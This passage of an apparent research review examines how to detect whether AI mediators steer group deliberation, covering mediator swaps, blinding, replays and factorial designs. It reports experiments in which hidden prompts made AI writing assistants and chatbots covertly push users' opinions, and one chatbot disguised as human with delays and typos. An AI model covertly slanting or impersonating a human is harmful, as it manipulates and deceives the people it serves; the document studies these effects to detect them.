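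The calculation also depends on the slants being equally strong. If one mediator pushed its groups up by 0.5 points and another with a weaker slant pushed its groups down by 0.1, the results would be the same without any common movement. The gap of 0.6 would still be a sound estimate of steering between these two mediators, but the midpoint would wrongly suggest common movement. Ratings of held-out texts can help detect this problem.

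A large gap does not require a large study. If changes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap requires about

groups per mediator = 2 × (2.8 × 0.6 / gap)².

That is 16 groups per mediator for a gap of 0.6 points, but about 140 for a gap of 0.2.

### Opinionated writing assistants

Later work builds on an experiment in which people wrote alone. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden prompt made one group's assistant argue that social media is good for society and the other group's argue that it is bad.

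In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. Relative to the unaided group, the favourable assistant raised opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one lowered it by 0.19. The gap between them is 0.41, and half of that, about 0.2, is a small effect, but the task took about six minutes. The midpoint between the two assisted groups is 0.015 above the unaided group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so there is no sign that the assistants pushed opinion in a common direction.

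The assistants had a larger effect on what people wrote. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of the effect, since it was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on their posts, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

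Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant argued for a participant's likely view, 10 per cent said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it argued against that view, 30 per cent said so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced. About 20 per cent of participants whose assistant argued against them thought that it had influenced their argument, compared with 34 per cent of those whose assistant agreed with them. A mediator that favoured a group's majority would therefore draw complaints mainly from the minority, and even most of the minority might not notice the slant.

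Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made people reluctant to change it. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but the data cannot show whose opinions changed. After the task, the researchers asked participants what they had believed before it, and the assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14 per cent of a standard deviation.

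### Biased autocomplete

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several members of the same team. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those who received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

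A third group read the AI system's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions changed less, so the arguments alone do not seem to explain the whole effect. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have inferred their attitudes from what they had just written, or adjusted their attitudes to match it, but the experiments were not designed to test this. If she is right, the critique stage in caucus mediation could have a similar effect, because members who write in response to a slanted statement may adopt some of its framing.

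Unlike the 2023 experiment, the second experiment measured participants' opinions weeks in advance. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group.

However, each topic was tested with only one slant. The comparison with the control group therefore combines the effect of the slant with the effect of having an assistant at all, and there is no opposite shift from which to calculate a midpoint. Adding an assistant with the opposite slant on each topic would have made this a true swap.

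### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar result among 2,610 people who discussed real personal conflicts with a sycophantic AI system. A label warning that the system might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

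By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their own party made it less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Perhaps people discount an opponent more readily than a source they know only to be imperfect. But because ChatGPT was trying to correct false beliefs, the warning also protected those beliefs.

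Organisers therefore cannot assume that telling a citizens' assembly about a mediator's slant will cancel the slant's effect. A mild warning may lower trust without stopping the steering, while a partisan warning may lead some members to reject accurate information.

### Partisan chatbots

The closest experiment to a mediator swap on political questions is *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024). They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants did not know that the chatbot might have a slant.

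In one task, participants rated obscure political topics before and after discussing them. American liberals usually support two of the topics, multifamily housing and a 1900 wildlife law called the Lacey Act. Conservatives usually support the other two, acting alone in foreign policy and covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. Each participant discussed one topic from each pair.

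The table gives the effect of each slanted version compared with the neutral one. Positive numbers mean a more conservative change of opinion, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Topic and participants | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85* | +0.98* |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79* | +0.19 |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | +0.01 | +1.44* |
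| Liberal topic, Republicans | +0.20 | +1.42* |

These numbers are differences in log-odds, not points on the rating scale. For Democrats discussing a conservative topic, the gap between the two slanted versions is 0.98 + 0.85 = 1.83, so the odds of a more conservative change were about six times as high with the conservative version as with the liberal one (e^1.83 ≈ 6.2).

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. Those who talked to the version with the opposite slant moved towards priorities usually associated with the other party. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

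When asked, 54 per cent of participants who used a slanted version of the chatbot recognised that it was biased, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising the bias protected them. This evidence is weak because only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias. They were also not a random group, since people the chatbot failed to persuade may have been more likely to call it biased. The same caution applies to the finding that, in some analyses, people who said they knew more about AI than average were less affected.

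In the budget task, the three versions did not differ significantly in their use of persuasion techniques, such as repetition or appeals to authority, but they did emphasise different aspects. For example, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Researchers who check a mediator for slant should therefore ask raters what a text emphasises and leaves out, as well as whether it uses loaded language.

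### Why a null result between two models clears neither

Fisher and colleagues' results on the liberal topics show how a mediator swap could miss steering when both mediators share a slant. The neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on these topics, and the liberal version moved them no further. A study comparing only these two versions would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that neither steered anyone. Opinions ended up quite different with the conservative version.

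This doesn't prove that the neutral version had a liberal slant, because a plain description of a wildlife law may make most people like it. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans have no settled position on obscure issues and that support had reached a ceiling. The neutral version had looked balanced on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire about economic and social views, where it declined to take a stance on 76 per cent of the questions. But a mediator that declines to state opinions when asked can still favour one side when it explains an issue.

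Swapping off-the-shelf models carries the same risk, because developers train them on overlapping text and often on similar human ratings. Suppose one commercial model pushes groups towards closing the street by 0.5 points and another by 0.4, while the members' own arguments have no net effect. The models differ by only 0.1 points, and the average shift of 0.45 points looks like the result of good arguments. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested does not rule out steering by any of them.

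An equivalence test cannot rule out steering, because two models with nearly the same effect could both leave groups far from where a different kind of mediator would have left them.

Adding mediators with deliberately opposed slants lets researchers see where each commercial model falls between them. If a mediator built to favour closure produces a shift of +0.5 and its opposite produces −0.1, a commercial model at +0.45 behaves much like the first. This comparison doesn't locate a neutral point, because the two built mediators may share a slant. Groups with a human mediator or no mediator provide a separate reference, with the usual limitations of a human baseline.

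Researchers can also reverse the proposal, asking half the groups whether the street should close and the other half whether it should stay open. A mediator that tends to favour whatever the question proposes would push the two halves towards opposite outcomes, so support for closure would be higher in the groups asked about closing. This difference would appear even if every commercial model had the same tendency. Reversing the proposal could test one possible explanation for the Habermas Machine results, since all five shifts in the citizens' assembly were towards agreeing with the proposal as worded. It would not detect a shared preference for pedestrian streets, which would push both halves the same way.

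### From individuals to live groups

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned live groups to mediators with opposed slants, though it could have missed a journal article. Several experiments come close. Parisi and colleagues compared three commercial models as facilitators, but did not select or build them to have particular slants. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* randomly assigned 138 groups of three to a facilitator that advised each member privately, to one that addressed the whole group, or to no facilitator. It did not vary which side the facilitator favoured.

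Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed undisclosed AI teammates, some supportive and others contrarian, in small online groups with a total of 786 people. Participants rated the contrarian teammates as more conflictual than the supportive ones (4.25 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale), which shows that an AI can maintain an assigned stance in a live discussion. But opposing whatever others say is different from favouring one side of an issue, and the study measured whether people recognised the AI teammates, not whether people's opinions changed.

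The effects on individuals may be larger or smaller in groups. In a live chat, members can challenge a slanted summary or supply a missing argument, which should weaken the mediator's influence. They can also repeat the mediator's points to one another, which would strengthen it. In caucus mediation, members don't talk to one another, so their situation is closer to that of someone talking to a partisan chatbot. Running the swap in both formats with the same two mediators would show how much direct contact protects members.

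### Commercial models, prompts and fine-tuning

Swapping one commercial model for another tests the products organisers would actually use. But the models also differ in competence and in the length and tone of what they write, so a difference in results may have little to do with slant. The reason for the difference matters to a researcher studying slant, though it may not matter to an organiser choosing between two products.

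Prompting one model with opposed slants keeps most of these features equal, but the model may not keep the slant it was given. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant began to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers had to insert a second hidden prompt just before the participant's latest sentence. With both prompts in place, raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view, compared with 62 per cent when it completed a sentence the participant had begun.

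A mediator may be even harder to keep slanted, because it is meant to represent what members have said. If all five residents want the street closed, a mediator prompted to oppose closure may still produce a statement in favour. The check on held-out texts should therefore include lopsided groups as well as divided ones.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the slant would not depend on an instruction in each discussion. Jakesch and colleagues fine-tuned a model from 2022, but the resulting models did not consistently produce the intended opinion. Because the model was so early, this is weak evidence about what is possible with current ones. Fine-tuning also requires many training examples, so Fisher and colleagues used prompts instead. Prompting is the better choice for a first swap in live groups because the researchers can check it quickly and keep everything else about the model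 the same.

### Does an exaggerated slant say anything about ordinary use?

Jakesch and colleagues gave their model a strong slant because they wanted to know whether a model like that could change opinions at all. As in the coin-flip trial with data analysts, the slant was stronger than an ordinary mediator's would usually be.

Researchers exaggerate slants partly because mild ones are hard to detect. Suppose raters score texts from −3 (strongly against closure) to +3 (strongly in favour), and the two mediators score −2 and +2. Their scores differ by 4 points, so the gap of 0.6 points in the earlier example is 0.15 points of steering for each point of slant. An ordinary mediator that scores +0.5 should then move groups by about 0.075 points more than a balanced one. Detecting that difference directly would take about 1,000 groups per mediator, or 10,000 people in all, compared with 32 groups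 for the exaggerated slants.

The estimate of 0.075 assumes that steering grows in proportion to slant. It would be too low if members discount an obvious slant but miss a mild one, and too high if they easily correct a mild one. It also assumes that raters can see everything that makes a text persuasive.

Testing with an exaggerated slant is more realistic if someone might build one in on purpose. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, called bias explicitly built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario" in a statement reported by Scientific American. If a council worries that a supplier might instruct its mediator to favour a development project, a mediator prompted to have a strong slant is close to what the council fears.

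### Varying the dose

A dose design tests several strengths of influence instead of two extremes. With a procedure like the Habermas Machine's, researchers could slant none, four, eight or all sixteen candidate statements and compare the final ratings. If steering rises steadily with the number of slanted candidates, researchers can more easily estimate the effect of a mild slant. If steering appears only when more than eight are slanted, the estimate of 0.075 points in the street example would be too high.

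*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* varied the share of AI agents taking part as ordinary group members. In sessions of 24 participants, people and agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape. They earned more when their descriptions matched. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

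| Share of AI agents | Human participants | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

The smallest share of agents (12.5 per cent) strengthened agreement, the two middle shares weakened it, and the largest (75 per cent) made it almost as strong as at the smallest share. But participants settled on descriptions containing words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when there were few agents, and words such as "triangle" and "square" when there were many. People also said they agreed less with the group's final description at the largest share.

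The agents shared a slant toward geometric descriptions, although no one had told them to prefer these and the setting was not political. They started with similar wording and changed it less than people changed theirs, so people did more of the adapting once agents made up a third of the group.

The pattern across the five shares is much less certain than the paper's significance tests imply. The participant numbers match one session per share, so each test compares one group with another. In another session with 33.3 per cent agents, a smaller version of the model produced a similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the larger model. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model's weaker consistency between rounds, which is plausible, but two sessions with the same model might also have differed that much by chance. It would take several sessions at each share to tell.

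## What does hiding the author of a statement show?

Hiding the author shows how much of a statement's influence comes from people's beliefs about who wrote it, but not whether the statement is slanted.

Blinding means keeping participants, raters or analysts unaware of who or what wrote a text. It lets researchers test whether people's general trust or distrust of AI affected them, which swapping one AI mediator for another cannot show. Such attitudes may have affected the Habermas Machine groups, whose members knew that an algorithm wrote their statements.

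### Separating the text from its label

In the full design, researchers collect statements from a human mediator and an AI mediator, then label each one as written by a human or an AI, so that half of the labels are false. They randomly assign participants to the four resulting conditions. This invented table shows how much the mean rating for closing the street rises in each condition.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
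|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Written by an AI | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The content effect is the difference between the rows. The AI's text raises support by 0.4 points more than the human's under the "human" label and by 0.2 points more under the "AI" label, an average of 0.3. The label effect is the difference between the columns. The "AI" label lowers support for the human's text by 0.1 points and for the AI's text by 0.3, an average effect of −0.2. The interaction is how much more the "AI" label lowers support for the AI's text than for the human's, which is 0.2 points.

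If an organiser labelled everything truthfully, a content effect of +0.4 and a label effect of −0.3 would nearly cancel out. The organiser would see only +0.4 and +0.5, and might conclude that the choice of mediator hardly matters. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment on emotional support that found this pattern. People generally rated AI-written replies as more supportive, but felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. With accurate labels, human and AI replies did equally well.

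A content effect may arise simply because the AI's text is longer or better argued, without any slant. To study slant, researchers can replace the two rows with mediators that slant in opposite directions. They can also add a control group that reads something irrelevant, to see how much ratings change when people read no argument. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used paragraphs on coral reefs and lighthouses for this purpose.

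### The AI penalty

Many people say they would rather not have an AI run a deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed each of 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly attributed to an AI and three to humans. Willingness to take part was 0.30 points lower for tasks attributed to an AI, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. This "AI penalty" is small, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty.

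The respondents had only read about the deliberation they were judging. People who have taken part in one seem less sceptical. In their 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues note that users of Gelauff and colleagues' automated moderator rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did.

People also judge arguments more harshly when they know that an AI wrote them. In *Large language models can argue in convincing ways about politics, but humans dislike AI authors*, Palmer and Spirling asked people to compare crowdworkers' arguments about American politics with a language model's. The model's arguments did at least as well when judges did not know who wrote them, but judges who knew preferred the human ones. *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* reports that participants rated arguments as less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one.

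None of these results shows that an AI label makes a text less influential. Someone can dislike the author, give the argument a low rating and still change their mind. Ibrahim and colleagues' warning about sycophancy lowered trust in the AI system without reliably reducing its influence. Trust and influence can also fall together. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased made it less persuasive. The warning also lowered people's willingness to use AI this way again by 0.20 standard deviations and their trust in chatbots by 0.10, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

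The penalty still matters for research on steering because it can affect who takes part. If people who distrust AI leave when they see the label, the remaining groups will differ between arms, and their final ratings may differ too.

### Do labels change opinions?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured opinions directly. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference (−2.89 to +0.80) includes zero. Results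 were almost identical with the AI label and with no label.

The paper calls the effects "nearly equivalent", which is slightly too strong. It reports no equivalence test, and the interval includes the possibility that the AI label reduces the message's effect by almost 30 per cent compared with the human label. The study also cannot show whether AI-written and human-written messages differ in their effect, because GPT-4o wrote all the messages.

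In a second experiment in July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. An equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

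However, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every arm said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so almost nobody learned anything new from the label. The experiment is good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot makes little difference, but it does not show how people would have reacted to the same arguments if they had thought a human was making them.

In a third arm, the label came with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support rose less, by 6.3 points, but about half the effect remained. A label that only identifies the mediator as an AI may therefore protect a group much less than one that also discloses what its designers told it to do.

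### When people believe they are talking to a human

Two experiments led some people to believe that a chatbot was human. In the first, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o, labelled as either an AI or an "expert", then argued against it. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels.

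*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants in the two treatment arms debated Claude Sonnet 4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.9 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 9.2.

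Part of this difference may arise because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who would otherwise have made up about a third of the human-label arm. Including them would cut the difference from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed as much as people in the AI-label arm, and to less than 2 if they had not changed at all. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they may have kept the most gullible participants. They also suggest that people have grown warier of AI and care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, which might explain why Boissin and colleagues found no difference.

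Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study also rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral than the supposedly human one. This counts against Sætra's conjecture that people are less wary of AI because they think it is neutral. But this chatbot was openly arguing against participants' beliefs, whereas a mediator presents its statements as the group's view. None of these experiments labelled a group statement, so it remains unclear whether people give an AI mediator more or less authority when they know it is an AI.

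### Slant that survives blinding

Suppose an AI mediator writes statements slanted towards closing a street. Researchers tell half the groups that an AI wrote the statements and tell the other half nothing about the author. Support for the closure rises by 0.5 points in both halves. If the second half did not know that an AI was the author, neither deference to AI nor distrust of it explains the rise. The slant could still explain all of it, because both halves read equally slanted text. A blinded experiment that finds no difference is therefore evidence only about the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the statements.

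Blinding may make slanted text more influential. If people discount what they believe an AI wrote, as Ballot and colleagues' results suggest, hiding the author removes that caution. A blinded trial would overestimate how much the mediator would steer an assembly that knew an AI wrote the statements. If people instead defer to AI, the trial would underestimate the steering.

Researchers can measure this by combining the label with a mediator swap. Suppose the gap between groups with opposed mediators is 0.6 points when nobody knows the author and 0.4 when everyone knows it is an AI. The label has reduced steering by 0.2 points, but most of the steering remains. If changes vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.6, a study needs about 280 groups in each of the four conditions, or some 5,600 people in groups of five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction.

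The charity study and Hewitt and colleagues used a more limited form of blinding that hides only which AI system is being used. It does not control for attitudes to AI in general.

### How people recognise the author

Style, length and speed can all reveal an AI. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's messages were so much longer than the human facilitators' that removing the name from the screen would have done little to hide that an AI wrote them. Ballot and colleagues tried to make their chatbot pass for a human by adding delays and occasional spelling mistakes, running the experiment only during office hours, and having a second copy of the model rewrite each reply in a more human tone. Many participants still doubted that it was human.

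Caucus mediation is easier to blind than a live chat because members see only finished statements. Researchers can set the same length for human and AI statements and release each one after the same delay. But if they also rewrite the AI's text to sound human, they are testing a different text from the one members would normally read.

Researchers should check whether blinding worked by asking participants to guess the author and comparing the guesses for AI and human statements. Suppose 100 people read an unlabelled statement by an AI and another 100 read one by a human. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second guess "AI", the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. People did better than chance, so something revealed the author. If the figures were 60 and 58, people would lean towards guessing "AI" whoever wrote the text, with no sign that they could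 tell the authors apart. In a study of people who deliberate in groups, the margin of error is wider because guesses from members of the same group are not independent.

Readers can find it fairly hard to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a short message. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 per cent of the participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The experiment included no human-written messages for comparison, and it took place in 2024.

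Researchers should ask who wrote the statement only after participants give their final position rating, because asking earlier would invite suspicion. Even then, someone who found a statement unconvincing may guess "AI" for that reason, so the guess partly reflects the text's effect. Excluding people who guess correctly can also make the study arms incomparable, as in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. Boissin and colleagues found the same result with and without people who suspected an AI, but warn that such exclusions weaken causal conclusions. The main analysis should therefore include everyone.

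### Blinding raters, analysts and the mediator

Knowing the source of a statement can also bias the people who rate how far it leans. A rater who knows that a statement came from the mediator built to favour closure may find support for closure in a neutral sentence. Researchers should therefore remove names and condition labels and give raters the statements from all arms in a single random order.

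The same applies when a language model does the rating. University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* reports that most of the models in a study by Germani and Spitale agreed slightly less with an argument when told that another AI had written it. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* recommends removing all information about the author from the prompt.

Researchers should also hide the condition from the mediator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr never sent the label condition to the server that ran their chatbot, so the chatbot could not write differently for people who had seen a warning.

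Analysts' choices can change the result. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe the label, the estimated penalty for the AI label compared with the human one grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points (P = 0.063). They had planned that analysis in advance, but a researcher hoping to find an AI penalty could choose such an exclusion after seeing its effect. To prevent this, a colleague can rename the study arms "P" and "Q" and withhold the key until the analysts have fixed their exclusions and calculations.

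Analysts may still work out which arm is which from the transcripts, or from ratings that moved in the expected direction. They should therefore receive the raters' scores instead of the transcripts, and decide what to exclude before they see any final position ratings.

### Is it acceptable to conceal the author?

Members of a citizens' assembly help to make public decisions, so they have a strong claim to know who or what is shaping their discussion. Concealing an AI mediator deceives them even if its statements are perfectly balanced, and it may also be illegal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system.

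Researchers can hide the author of a statement without lying if participants agree in advance not to know. They can tell participants that each statement may come from a person or an AI, and that they will reveal which at the end. However, this encourages participants to look for clues, and it does not create a firm belief that the author is human.

A false label is harder to justify. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had told the survey platform they were willing to join deceptive studies. They instructed the chatbot to admit to being an AI if asked, and afterwards explained the deception and let participants withdraw their data. These are good precautions, although people who agree to join deceptive studies may be more suspicious than most.

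Gallegos and colleagues also told participants the truth about the authorship afterwards. This corrects a false belief about the author, but the shift in opinion can remain, as it did in Williams-Ceci's autocomplete experiment. A participant who learns the truth after a binding vote also can no longer change that vote.

Another worry is that people will turn against AI mediation once they discover the concealment. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* offers limited reassurance. Participants rated real and AI-generated answers from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* without knowing which were which. After the researchers revealed the source, over 90 per cent kept their earlier opinions about AI in public debate. Those who changed their opinions became more favourable to it but also saw more need for regulation. However,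 participants had only rated other people's debate answers, and people might react more strongly to learning that an AI had drafted their own group's statement.

Hiding the author is easiest to defend in a trial with willing participants and no public decision at stake. Even there, if the research question can be answered that way, it is better to have participants agree beforehand that either a person or an AI may have written the statement than to label it falsely. An assembly whose decision counts should know from the start that its mediator is an AI.

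## Can the effect of arguments be measured apart from the mediator's?

Researchers can only partly separate the effect of arguments from the mediator's. They can measure how a mediator changes what members read, and how far members' opinions move after reading one another's arguments, the mediator's statement, or both. But to divide an opinion change cleanly into a share due to reasons and a share due to everything else, they need assumptions that they cannot check against the data.

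Comparing mediators measures their total effect. Suppose groups with mediator B end up 0.6 points more in favour of closing a street to cars than groups with mediator A. B may have passed on more of the members' arguments for closure, added a sound argument of its own, or described closure as the group's shared view before it was one. Any of these could produce the difference, and each counts as steering. Someone who objects only to influence that bypasses people's reasons would mind the false description much more than the sound argument, but the comparison doesn't show which of the three moved the groups.

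### Replaying the same opinions

In a replay, researchers give several mediators the same set of opinions from a past group and compare the resulting statements, without holding a new discussion. Because the inputs are the same, any systematic difference between the statements comes from the mediators.

Suppose five residents' paragraphs about closing the street have an average position of 0.60, on a scale from 0 (against closure) to 1 (for it). Mediators A and B each draft 100 statements from these paragraphs. A's drafts average 0.61 and B's average 0.72, so A departs from its inputs by 0.01 and B by 0.12. The researchers then repeat this with paragraphs from many other groups to check that the departures are not peculiar to these five residents.

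Unlike a mediator swap, a replay can reveal a slant that all the mediators share, because it compares each mediator's statements with the members' own words. But it is hard to decide what counts as a faithful statement. It could match the average opinion, give every argument equal space, or give minorities extra weight, as the Habermas Machine's revised statements did.

A position score also doesn't show which arguments a statement leaves out, so raters should list the arguments in the residents' paragraphs and mark which ones each statement keeps, drops or adds. If the residents gave six arguments for closure and six against, and B's drafts typically keep five for and two against, B's selection favors closure even if the drafts contain no loaded language.

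The method works best for first drafts. A past group's recorded critiques respond to the original mediator's statement, so another mediator writing a revision would have to answer objections to a text it didn't write.

### Models that changed posts they were told to preserve

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this method to social media posts. They gave nine language models from five families human-written arguments and Twitter posts on 13 contested topics, and asked them to turn the arguments into posts or improve the Twitter posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers then scored each original and each new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers took the difference between the two scores as the model's bias.

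The models shifted the texts in consistent directions. When Google's Gemma 3 improved Twitter posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the team work, the models tended to shift texts towards support for gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Biases were largely similar across model families, which is another reason not to treat two commercial models as independent checks on each other.

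Where they had enough data, the researchers used equal numbers of posts for and against each topic. With this balance, a model that only made every post more emphatic would make supporters' posts more favorable and opponents' posts less favorable, and the two shifts would roughly cancel out.

Asking a model for its opinion was a poor substitute for testing how it rewrites posts. The correlation between the opinions the models stated and the biases they introduced was 0.41, so stated opinions accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in bias. On atheism, for example, the models expressed positive opinions but tended to move users' posts against it.

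The classifiers compare each text with typical human-written posts for and against the topic, so they might score polished, upbeat prose as closer to "in favour" whatever it argues. To check the scores, the team added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions, and the scores moved as expected. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. This shows that the scores respond to slant, but not that a score of zero means no bias. Human raters could help to settle that, and the paper recommends involving them.

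### Changes in text and changes in opinion

Everything described so far is a change in text. Nobody's opinion was measured before and after reading the rewritten posts, and the paper's claims about public opinion come from a model and simulations. In these, each user repeatedly averages their initial opinion with their neighbours' opinions as they appear after the AI has rewritten them. In the simplest version,

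shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias.

Here λ is the weight people give their initial opinion, and m is the weight the AI gives the original opinion when it rewrites a post. The one-off bias is the average change from rewriting everyone's initial opinion once. With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. The multiplier can exceed 1 only if λ is below 0.5.

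Simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users applied the rewriting measured in Gemma. When 60 per cent of users adopted it, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Such a ratio can also be large because the one-off bias is close to zero. The multiplier depends on people repeatedly reading rewritten opinions, and a bias has little chance to build up in a group of five that reads one or two statements. For deliberation, the measured changes in text are more useful than the multiplier.

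### Removing instructions one at a time

Researchers can also use a replay to find where a slant comes from. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain users' posts. They collected 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and gave Grok the instructions that X has published for the feature. Grok wrote three claims about each post in each of five runs, for 1,170 claims in all. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged which side each claim supported.

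For posts supporting abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For posts against abortion, most claims agreed with the post and 4 per cent opposed it. After adjustment for repeated claims about the same post, Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a post against abortion than with one supporting abortion rights (95 per cent credible interval 9 to 38).

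The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in the instructions in turn. One guideline told Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". Including it increased the gap by 20 points (11 to 28), and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased it.

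The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, so the result may not describe how Grok treats other issues. The method matters more than the finding to anyone buying a mediator. Most of the imbalance came from a short instruction that asked for objectivity and never mentioned abortion, and a reader probably could not have predicted this from the instructions alone. A council could run the same test on any mediator whose supplier disclosed the instructions.

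### Showing arguments and statements separately

A replay shows what a mediator does to a text, but not how the text affects people. Researchers can measure that with a factorial experiment. Every member writes an opinion, and the mediator drafts a statement for every group. The researchers then randomly assign groups to read the other members' arguments, the mediator's statement, both or neither, so that the two vary independently.

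The table shows two invented sets of results for the mean rise in support for closing the street.

| What members read | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Others' arguments | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Mediator's statement | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.4 |

In the first example, the statement raises support by 0.4 points whether or not members have read the arguments. If it worked only by passing on those arguments, it should have had little effect on people who had just read them in full. So the mediator's text must be adding something beyond the arguments.

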